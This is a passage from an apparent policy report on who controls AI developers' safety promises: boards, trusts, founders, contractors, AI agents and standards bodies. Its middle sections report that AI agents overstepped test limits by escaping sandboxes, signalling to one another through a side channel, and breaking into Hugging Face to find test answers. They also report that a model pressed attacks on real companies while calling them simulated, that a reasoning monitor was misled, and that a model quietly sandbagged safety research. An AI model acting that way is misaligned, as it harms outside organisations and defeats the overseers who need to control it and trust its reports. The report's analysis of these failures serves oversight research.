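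The conditions could also change. Fortune (2026) quoted a prediction that OpenAI would ask the attorneys general to modify the conditions if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable valuation.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic gave a similar role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was designed to have five trustees who hold no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The Trust gradually gained the right to elect a majority of the board. The lawyers who designed it wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. They called this a "failsafe", and Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". AI Lab Watch found in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024) that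 the Trust's rights in the company's charter were harder to change, because doing so took both a set stockholder vote and 75% of the board.

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 changed who holds these powers. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, and the Trust holds another that elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders decide by majority how to vote their share. Dario Amodei, who signed the Accord, therefore needs three of the other six founders to agree with him.

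In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the share prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Employees have special voting shares for this purpose, roughly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If he is right, Fried and Reiter's account of the kill switch, in which investors might end the Trust to protect their returns, is out of date. Founders and employees may care more about the mission than investors do, but they include the executives whom the Trust is supposed to check.

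The Trust has no direct power to dismiss Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it would have to act through the directors it elects. In April 2026, one of the four directors it had elected was Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister. Unless she voted against her brother, the Trust would have had to replace her or win over one of the three directors it had not elected. Before the listing, some decisions also needed either 61% of the directors or the consent of a particular director chosen by investors, so the Trust's four directors, 57% of the seven-member board, could not make those decisions alone.

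The founders' control can end, but no date is set. If, for 90 consecutive days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds their special share, a 450-day transition begins, after which that share and the employees' voting shares disappear, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The Trust would keep its control of the board majority, while the people best placed to overrule it would lose their votes.

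### Founders who hold the votes

Control is simpler at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg can elect the whole board alone. He owns shares with ten votes each, which gave him about 61% of the vote in the company's 2025 proxy statement, although he owned only about an eighth of the stock. No colleague can stop him from keeping a safety promise or dropping it, so whether Meta honors an agreement depends on his continued interest in safety.

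Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, each hold about a quarter of the votes, which together make just over half. Neither signed the Accord. Pichai did, but Alphabet's board can remove him, and Page and Brin can replace the board whenever they vote together. If they disagree, the outside shareholders decide.

Musk's position resembles Zuckerberg's. SpaceX's public share offering in June 2026 concentrated power with him, according to The Straits Times. Musk would almost certainly decide whether to honour an agreement he signed, whichever company it committed.

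Among the founders who signed, Huang has the least control over his company. He owns less than 4% of Nvidia and his shares carry no extra votes, so the shareholders could replace him. They have little reason to after several years of extraordinary profits.

### Too little or too much?

OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's Trust both rest on the idea that investors will not protect the public, so somebody else should be able to overrule them. Fried and Reiter call these people guardians and argue that the arrangement is dangerous. Their case runs as follows:

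1. The company takes money from investors who want a profit, then lets people those investors did not choose decide how much profit to give up for a mission.
2. A mission such as benefiting humanity has no agreed measure, so no pay scheme can reward guardians for achieving it.
3. Guardians choose their own successors and answer to nobody else, so nobody can easily replace those who judge badly.
4. Nothing therefore reliably steers them towards the mission. They may give way to investors, or they may take drastic steps that hurt investors and set back the mission as well.

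Fried and Reiter call the second outcome in the last step "double trouble". They know of only three companies that have both investors and guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit, and they find double trouble at two of them.

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement worked quietly for two decades. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor. Unilever faced boycotts and lawsuits, and American states sold its securities. Unilever then gave the distributor permanent rights to sell the ice cream, against the directors' wishes.

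The other was OpenAI, whose directors removed Altman, apparently partly out of concern for safety. He returned to run the company, and most of them lost their seats. Sutskever and Murati, reportedly among the more safety-minded leaders, later left to found competitors.

The more common objection to guardians is that they will do too little. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review (2025), argues that a drift towards profit may be inevitable. It stresses the role of employees paid in shares, whom it calls "superstakeholders" because they have a financial interest and can walk out. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, another AI Lab Watch post from before the listing, complained that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

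The OpenAI crisis fits both accounts. The directors acted drastically, as Fried and Reiter fear, and then gave way to investors and to employees with shares, as one would expect from the note. It is harder to establish that the directors made OpenAI less safe. Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter demanding Altman's return, so their later departures can't simply be attributed to his dismissal. The board's stated complaint was about candour, and Fried and Reiter concede that the directors may have had other motives. The investors came close to losing their money, but in the end they did not.

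Three companies are too few to establish how likely a meltdown is when investors have no kill switch. Fried and Reiter emphasize that both companies without one suffered a meltdown. But if every such company had a 50% chance of a meltdown, two out of two would still melt down 25% of the time. If the chance were 80%, it would happen 64% of the time, so the record is compatible with either. The cases also differ a great deal. The Ben & Jerry's directors had limited powers and took 21 years to reach a crisis, while OpenAI's had full control and took four. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

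One kind of failure is also easier to see than the other. The dismissal of a chief executive quickly makes headlines, but if guardians allow a launch they should have stopped, outsiders may never hear of it. A count of known disasters will therefore tend to support Fried and Reiter. OpenAI's abandoned 2024 plan supports the opposite view, because it would have ended the nonprofit's control and the resistance that mattered came from two elected attorneys general.

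Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's present directors will soon repeat the board's 2023 removal of Sam Altman, because OpenAI presumably chose them to behave differently, rivals have caught up, and engineers could take a blocked project elsewhere. They expect the risk of a repeat to grow in the long run, as the people and politics change. They also accept that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little. That is the more pressing danger for someone relying on a safety promise, because a guardian who never objects provides no assurance beyond the chief executive's word.

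### Who can change a safety framework

A developer can more easily amend its safety framework to allow something the framework prohibits than break the framework outright. Whoever has the power to amend it therefore has the final say on what the company's promise means.

Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026. Many of the changes were clarifications, but some loosened a requirement the company had missed or was about to face. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and the new version allowed six months. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied one of its security standards to a model, it narrowed the range of insiders that the standard had to protect against. In version 3.0, released in February 2026, it withdrew an earlier commitment to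 pause. Anthropic publishes the old versions alongside the new, so readers can trace these changes.

Under the 2024 version of the policy, the chief executive and an officer responsible for it proposed changes. The board approved them after consulting the Trust, which could not veto them.

Version 3.2, of 29 April 2026, gave the Trust more definite powers. The Trust may now request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, which estimate the dangers of its deployed models. Anthropic selects the reviewers but needs the Trust's approval for them, and the Trust also receives regular briefings. The approval requirement helps with a weakness in the Accord, under which a company picks its own auditor. But the Trust can only accept or refuse Anthropic's candidates, and a review does not stop a launch. These powers are also less secure than the Trust's right to elect directors, which is in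 the charter, because they are in a policy that Anthropic has rewritten repeatedly.

OpenAI's equivalent, the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, leaves final decisions on releases to the chief executive or a delegate, after advice from an internal safety group, though the board can reverse them. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Foundation committee's power to halt a release comes from the conditions set by the attorneys general, so management cannot remove it by editing the framework.

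The frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published in 2025 give nobody outside the company a vote on changes. Google DeepMind's relies on internal councils, and at Meta and xAI the controlling shareholder could insist on any amendment. California's SB 53 still allows all of these companies to weaken their promises, but it requires a large developer that makes a material change to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

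### What an independent board committee adds

The Accord's fourth layer is meant to provide a check of this kind at every company. Under stock exchange rules, directors generally count as "independent" if they have no job at the company and no significant business with it. Such a director can still owe the seat to a founder. If Meta's committee blocked a model that Zuckerberg wanted to release, its members would still need his votes to be re-elected.

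Anthropic has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). In April, the Trust elected Narasimhan to the board and the common stockholders elected Liddell. The founders now have a majority of the votes for seats that the Trust does not fill, so if Liddell still holds one of those seats, half the committee depends on the founders' votes. Nasdaq rules would normally require independent directors to oversee board nominations. Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls a majority of the board, and the company has put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

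OpenAI already has a committee that can halt a release, so a new one would add little. Having several members who sit on only one of its two boards would help OpenAI more.

Even a committee that cannot overrule a founder can change what the directors know. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety before a deadly listeria outbreak. Committee members who ignored an auditor's warning about a model would be in a similar position, so they have a personal reason to press management. This incentive is strongest at Delaware companies with stockholders willing to sue, and weaker at SpaceX, which moved its incorporation to Texas.

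Committee members can also resign without the founder's permission. When a director of a listed American company leaves over a disagreement about how it operates, the company must report the departure within four business days and describe the disagreement. Outsiders who cannot see the auditor's findings can still watch for these reports.

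## Control over researchers, contractors, operators and AI agents

A board committee can order management to keep a promise, but other people run the tests. The Accord's promise that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" depends on people far below the six executives who signed it, and on some who work for other organisations. Earlier in 2026, before the signing, models from four of the six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) had already done what the promise rules out by breaking into outside computers during security tests. No executive wanted this, and in some cases the developer did not find out for months.

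In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic writes that many of its safety goals need people in many departments to coordinate. This promise also needs outsiders to cooperate, and a developer has a different hold over each group:

| Who has to act | What gives the developer control | Where the control ends |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Employment, access permissions | At problems that nobody reports upwards |
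| Security staff | Employment, authority to stop a test | At their judgement of what counts as serious |
| Data contractors | Contract terms, limited access | At mistakes in the developer's own settings |
| Outside evaluators | Flow-down clauses, audit rights, access to the model | At machines that the evaluator configures |
| Cloud hosts | Contract terms, encryption | At the developer's dependence on the host |
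| Business customers | Terms of use, filters, the power to cut off service | At the systems the customer connects to the model |
| AI agents | Training, instructions, permissions, monitoring | At routes that nobody thought to block |
| Holders of released weights | A licence | At the moment of release, for practical purposes |

### A test OpenAI ran itself

Developers have the most control over their own employees. They decide what each employee works on, which systems each can access and who keeps their job. Yet the most serious of the 2026 incidents happened in a test that OpenAI's own staff ran on the company's infrastructure.

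OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of how well the company's models could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards turned off so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The models worked as agents inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. Starting on 8 July, they got out through an unknown flaw in supporting software. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers.

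OpenAI's staff had received several warnings. In May, agents began using the same software to leave each other messages, and by 26 May some were reaching the internet through it. An internal team noticed some of this around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the security test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity caused a full outage of the software. OpenAI took it offline, made fixes and resumed its security tests on 7 July, a day before the escape.

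A flaw in another company's product let the agents out of the test environment, but OpenAI ran that environment and could have stopped the test. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Nobody had disobeyed an order. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, and the on-call staff made a judgement that turned out badly. The staff would not have had to make that judgement if a standing rule had required them to stop any test in which agents open an unapproved channel.

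Once leaders understood the problem, they could act quickly. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training of the research model mainly responsible for the incident. Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Anthropic had used the same power over its staff that spring to move roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and to freeze changes to its training environments for about a month, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Even so, some of its reviewers dismissed automated warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, and those environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

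An outsider who wants to know whether an executive controls such tests should therefore ask who may approve them and who monitors them. In an August letter to Mark Zuckerberg, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked who at Meta could authorise a test with reduced safeguards, and whether Meta's staff had monitored the test that went wrong as it ran (Senator Blunt Rochester's office, 2026).

### One contractor, four developers

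The Meta test took place at Irregular, a start-up with offices in Israel and the United States that tests unreleased models for several developers. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated company and retrieve hidden information. The test environment was supposed to have no internet connection, but a set-up error left one open.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched old records and found its first cases. Its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious case, the evaluation's fictional target had the same name as a real company's web domain. Claude attacked that company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data.

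OpenAI, Meta and Google then acknowledged that their models had also broken into real systems from Irregular's environment. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported separate incidents in its own tests. OpenAI (2026) explained on 4 August that two of these incidents involved one of its models.

| Developer | Who ran the environment | How the models got online | Who could have prevented it |
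|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | OpenAI | Through an unknown software flaw | OpenAI, which had warnings from May |
| Anthropic | Irregular | Through a connection left open by mistake | Anthropic and Irregular, by Anthropic's account |
| OpenAI (Irregular test) | Irregular | Through a connection left open by mistake | Irregular, by OpenAI's account |
| Meta | Irregular | Through a connection left open by mistake | Irregular, by Meta's account |
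| Google | Irregular | Through a connection left open by mistake | Irregular, which controlled the connection |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | AISI | AISI gave them access on purpose | AISI, which set no rules for using the internet |

Meta and Anthropic assigned blame differently. Meta attributed the error to Irregular and promised a "full retrospective", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*. Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and wrote that either company could have reduced the risk by checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests live. Anthropic's account is more convincing, because a developer that switches off a model's safeguards can insist on proof that the sandbox is sealed.

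Google did not disclose its cases until the Wall Street Journal reported them in September. Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May, and Irregular told Google at the end of July. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google considered public disclosure unnecessary because, in its view, the model had done no damage. Google says the three companies were told. Pichai signed the Accord ten days after that article.

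Irregular's account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, explains why the error was easy to miss. Developers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours, and each round involves thousands of simulations. The models went astray in fewer than one in 10,000 of the advanced simulations, usually late in the run. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that an outside reader could not check any of this. Irregular did not say how many incidents there were in total. It also wrote that it had waited for all the relevant customers to comment publicly, though Google had not yet done so.

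Spot checks will usually miss failures this rare. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records after the fact. Its July search found six bad runs among 141,006, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them. Representative Casar's office pointed out in a letter that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months. A fourth incident, which became known in August, dated from January. AISI, by contrast, detected the activity in its tests within three days of starting them, after its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and contained it about an hour later.

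Because four developers relied on the same firm, one set-up error undermined all four. Anyone who had treated their safety practices as independent would have been too confident. The same could happen under the Accord if its signatories hire external auditors from the same few specialist companies.

### Passing the promise on

A pledge signed by a developer's chief executive binds a contractor only if the developer puts the pledged duty into their contract, using a flow-down clause. For example, a standard clause in American defence contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and to include the same duty in subcontracts that involve sensitive defence information.

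Anthropic began to do something similar in August. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The main ones are:

- seal the sandbox off from the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation;
- have the model try to escape from the sandbox, under close supervision, before the real test;
- confirm that the model can solve the task without leaving the permitted area;
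- state which systems are off limits, as an instruction;
- monitor each run live, and end it if the model breaks the rules.

The fourth practice corrects a mistake in Anthropic's prompts. Anthropic had incorrectly told Claude that it had no internet access, without instructing it to stay off the internet.

Anthropic can enforce these conditions because evaluators need its models. It paused outside cyber tests after the incidents and resumed them with the practices in place. But the evaluator still configures the machines, so the developer also needs a right to inspect them. Without that right, it has to rely on the evaluator's promise to comply. A claim for breach of contract may recover some money, but it cannot undo a break-in at a company that never agreed to take part.

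More control also makes outside testing less independent. If an evaluator needs the developer's approval for all its methods, tools and internet access, its findings are less useful to the public. Irregular argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, since real attackers have it. The developer's conditions should therefore cover containment and leave the evaluator free to choose what to test and what to conclude. A source quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) says Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

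### Data contractors, cloud hosts and customers

Data contractors write and grade the examples that developers use in training, often by talking to a model for hours. A developer can restrict what they see and end their contracts, but neither measure fixes faults in the developer's own systems. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic had not noticed the gap. Stricter terms for the contractors would not have switched the filters on, and although those filters served a different promise, the same limit applies here.

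As a cloud host's customer, a developer can negotiate security terms and encrypt its data, but the host owns the machines and can cut off the developer more easily than the developer can move elsewhere. A host also generally carries out any instruction that comes with valid credentials. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for its cloud systems and used them to create connections that could have exposed part of its internal infrastructure to the internet. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, another hosting company, and launched part of their attack from there. Modal said its own platform remained secure. It had kept its customers separate from one another, but this customer had left its application open to anyone.

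Business customers usually reach a model through the developer's servers, which lets the developer filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. These protections matter, since OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in such tests could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ordinary ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. But the developer sees much less of what happens on the customer's side. If a customer gives an agent passwords to a supplier's database, the developer may not know whether the supplier agreed. The Accord's phrase "in unintended ways" doesn't help here because it doesn't specify whose intentions count.

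A large enough customer may also refuse the developer's terms. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. A developer can keep its own promise by cutting off a customer, but the customer can take the same work to a competitor.

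### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer loses all of these powers when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's servers, filters or knowledge. Users can also retrain it to remove safety training, often cheaply. A licence can prohibit misuse, but the developer has to find the user and sue to enforce it, and the copies stay in circulation whatever the court decides.

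The signatories Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI have all released the weights of at least some models. *Life After Llama* describes how Meta turned away from that strategy with its Muse Spark model in 2026, but Meta cannot withdraw the Llama models that people have already downloaded. With open weights, a developer can keep the Accord's promise only through what it does before release: training the model well, testing it after trying to strip out its safeguards, and withholding it if it fails.

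A developer's loss of control over its model can also help defenders. Hugging Face ran a Chinese model on its own machines to respond to the July attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Its security team did not need permission from the model's developer, who could not have switched the model off during the response.

### AI agents as part of the workforce

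AI agents now do much of the work that a safety promise depends on, so an executive who promises secure systems is increasingly making a promise about the agents' work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its August Risk Report that Claude produces a "large majority" of the code that enters the company's main codebases.

The usual ways of controlling workers don't work well on AI agents, because an agent has no salary or professional licence to lose and nobody can sue it for breach of contract. The developer has to rely on training, instructions, access permissions and monitoring, each of which failed in at least one of the 2026 incidents.

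In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because Claude kept describing the real internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic later decided that it had trusted that reasoning too much. When its researchers replayed parts of the run by Claude Mythos 5 and added signs that the targets were real, the model generally continued its attack until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 responded better to clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and went ahead much less often. So clear limits on authority help, but how much they help depends on the model.

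Newer models behaved better in a simulated exercise, but still not reliably. Anthropic designed the exercise so that a model could solve it only by going out of bounds. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that models may behave differently in the real world. However, evaluators repeat such tests thousands of times, and at a 30% rate, ten independent runs have a 97% chance of producing at least one violation. An open connection is therefore still dangerous, even with a better-behaved model.

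When Anthropic tested its new live monitors on the incidents, they reliably caught the behaviour. A separate monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from that reasoning that the targets were simulated. A company that uses one AI system to supervise another needs the supervisor to check network traffic as well as the supervised system's reasoning.

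Agents can also fail at safety work. Anthropic's July search for incidents used AI agents, which missed a set of records from sessions with internet access, including those of the January break-in. Anthropic found the omission only while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and then scanned about 481 million transcripts to check that nothing worse had been missed. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

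Instructing an agent to do a task doesn't prove that the agent did it. Suppose a manager tells an agent to check 500 test environments for open connections, and the agent reports that all 500 passed. The manager could have deliberately left a few connections open beforehand. If the agent passed those environments too, the manager can't rely on the report. The same check works on human inspectors, but managers have more reason to use it on an agent, which can produce a convincing report in seconds.

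### When employees push back

Employees can hold an executive to a safety promise, or refuse work they think is wrong. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. In response, Google let its contract lapse and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers. Google kept its weapons pledge for nearly seven years, longer than many AI safety pledges have existed, then dropped it in February 2025.

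In 2026, Google and OpenAI employees signed an appeal for their employers to refuse the terms that Anthropic had rejected. Google employees were again prominent, providing almost 400 of the first 450 or so signatures, according to Engadget.

A broader letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers on the first day, all from companies building frontier models. They wanted the US government to support joint work with other countries on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) described this as a request for the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. That description is more accurate than the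 one in CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which presented the letter as a demand to slow down now.

The employees' open letter was hardly a challenge to company leadership. Dario Amodei signed it, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, whom Willison (2026) lists among the signers. OpenAI also issued a supportive statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter's request did not commit anyone to stop work or resign if a company raced ahead.

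Whether pressure of this kind helps an executive to commit depends on what the executive is promising. Suppose a developer pledges to hold back a dangerous model and a competitor then launches one. If the chief executive knows that a hundred senior researchers would leave over a broken pledge, the chief executive has more reason to keep it, and outsiders have more reason to believe it. The same researchers would make a promise to supply the Pentagon less believable. Employees may also oppose a safety measure that threatens their jobs or shares. "Pacing the Frontier" shows that many employees would welcome a coordinated slowdown. It is much weaker evidence that they would accept their own company slowing down while competitors did not.

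Pressure from employees may also weaken as AI agents take over more of the work. OpenAI's employees could force Altman's return in 2023 because the company could not function without them. If agents can do most of what the departing engineers did, a mass resignation does the company less harm, and a chief executive who wants to abandon a safety promise has less to fear from the staff.

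## What standards bodies can and cannot require

A developer that wants its contractors to test models safely has to describe safe testing in the contract. This is easiest to do by citing a standard, a published document that sets out an agreed way to make, test or manage something. Standards bodies gather experts, circulate drafts, collect objections and publish the text once enough members support it, but they have no inspectors and cannot fine anyone.

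In a standard, the word "shall" marks what a company must do to claim that it follows the standard. A company that doesn't make this claim can ignore the standard, unless a law or a contract gives it another reason to comply.

### Who writes AI standards

The members of the formal standards bodies are national standards organisations, not companies. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the AI committee of the two main international standards organisations, and each participating country has one vote. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC, two standards organisations that the EU recognises, run a joint AI committee called JTC 21. When a European standard passes, the members of CEN and CENELEC must give it the status of a national standard, as the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) notes. That duty applies to bodies such as the German standards institute, not to companies in Germany.

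The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency but not a regulator. It publishes guidance, such as its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Like ISO standards, NIST's guidance is optional unless another authority requires it.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined later. It mostly describes what its members already do. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) covers methods that members use or have considered for letting outsiders test models, and adds that prescribed standards "do not exist at this time". Outside assessors therefore design their tests differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

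### How a standard comes to bind a developer

A standard binds a developer when somebody with power over the developer adopts it. That person or authority, not the standards body, then enforces it.

| Route | What makes the standard matter | Who can enforce it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law that refers to a standard | The statute | The authority that the law names | Seek a fine or a court order |
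| Presumption of conformity | The company relies on the standard to show that it meets the EU AI Act | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | Prove that the company breaks the Act anyway, then fine it |
| Procurement | A condition in a government contract | The purchasing agency, and prosecutors if the company lied | Reject the bid, end the contract, recover money |
| Customer contract | A contract term | The customer | Sue, or stop buying |
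| Insurance | A condition of cover | The insurer | Charge more, refuse cover or reject a claim |
| Certification | The company's contract with a certifier | The certifier | Suspend or withdraw the certificate |

Procurement can be a strong way to make standards binding. The American defence contract clause on reporting cyber incidents also requires contractors to follow a NIST security publication, SP 800-171. In 2021 a contractor called MORSECORP reported a compliance score of 104 out of 110. A consultant told the company the next year that the true score was minus 142, and by the Justice Department's account the company took almost another year to correct its report. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case, which NIST could not have brought even though it wrote the requirements.

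A law can also refer to standards without requiring much. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards, but a developer could say that it incorporates very little. If a large developer commits to a standard in its framework, though, the state's attorney general can seek penalties if it fails to follow that commitment.

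Insurers and customers can demand whatever they like, but a developer can usually look for another insurer or customer, so this route works best when the insurer or customer is hard to replace.

### Presumption of conformity in the EU

The EU has the most developed link between AI law and standards. It works in five steps:

1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard on a particular requirement of the AI Act.
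2. JTC 21 drafts it, and the national bodies run a public consultation and vote.
3. The Commission checks the text against the Act.
4. If the text passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard meets the requirement.

A company may comply without following the standard, but then it has to show that it complies. A company that follows the standard is presumed to comply, and the European Commission explains that this presumption moves the burden of proof to the authorities. An authority that doubts a product then has to show that the product breaks the Act.

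So far one AI standard, EN 18286, has completed all five steps. It describes a quality management system for companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, but it took legal effect only on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. A company that adopted the standard in August therefore did not yet have the presumption of conformity. Most of the benefit is still to come, because the first rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

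The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, and the others are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The delay was one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules. The draft standard on risk management was open for public comment in Germany until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

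To save time, CEN and CENELEC have let AI standards skip the final vote if the consultation result is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. When a standard skips the vote, comments from the consultation are not addressed until the next version. The first version could therefore carry the presumption of conformity despite a flaw that somebody has already pointed out, unless the Commission catches it.

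In October 2026 the Commission also proposed to cut the average time to write a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). By comparison, Anthropic published eight versions of its safety framework in less than three years.

None of this yet applies to the general-purpose models that frontier developers train. The European Parliament points out that by October the Commission had not requested standards for them. The Commission instead directs developers to the EU's code of practice, but only a harmonised standard, written at the Commission's request, can give developers the presumption of conformity.

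### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

The standard that companies most often advertise is ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. ISO does not certify anyone itself, so a company hires a certification firm, ideally one that a national accreditation body has approved. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received its certificate from the audit firm Schellman.

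The certifier usually works in two stages. It first reads the company's AI policy, its method for assessing risks, its assessments of how its systems affect people, and a statement of which of the standard's 38 listed controls the company applies and why it leaves out the rest. The certifier then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company does what these documents describe, looking for evidence such as proof that internal audits took place and that managers dealt with the findings. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

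A certificate covers only the scope printed on it. In 2024, Amazon's cloud business announced a certificate that covered four named services. A customer told only that "Amazon is certified" would have learned very little about anything else the company sells.

Even within its scope, the certificate applies to the management system, not the model. Suppose two developers test the same model and find that it gives real help with making a pathogen. One developer's policy is to withhold such a model, and the other's is to release it with extra monitoring. If both wrote their criteria in advance, recorded the result and had the right manager approve the decision, a certifier could pass both, because it does not repeat the tests or decide how much risk is acceptable.

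A company can also have working procedures and a broken safeguard at the same time. Anthropic already had its certificate when its biological-weapons filters stopped covering some contractor chats. An auditor who reads a filtering procedure and samples some records can easily miss a filter that isn't running. The certificate still had some value, because a company that keeps proper records and names who is responsible for its safeguards can more easily trace such a fault after discovering it.

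The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve as the quality management standard for the AI Act, partly because the two treat risk differently. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so lost revenue counts. The Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and EN 18286 was created because of this difference.

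If a certified company stops following its procedures, the certifier can withdraw the certificate but cannot stop a launch. The company pays the certifier and can hire a different one next time.

### Why an expert's vote does not commit the employer

Many of the people who write standards work for companies that will decide whether to use them. They join through their national standards body, but under ISO's rules they act in a personal capacity when they propose wording and argue over drafts in a working group. The national body then forms a position, which should reflect a national consensus, and casts the country's vote.

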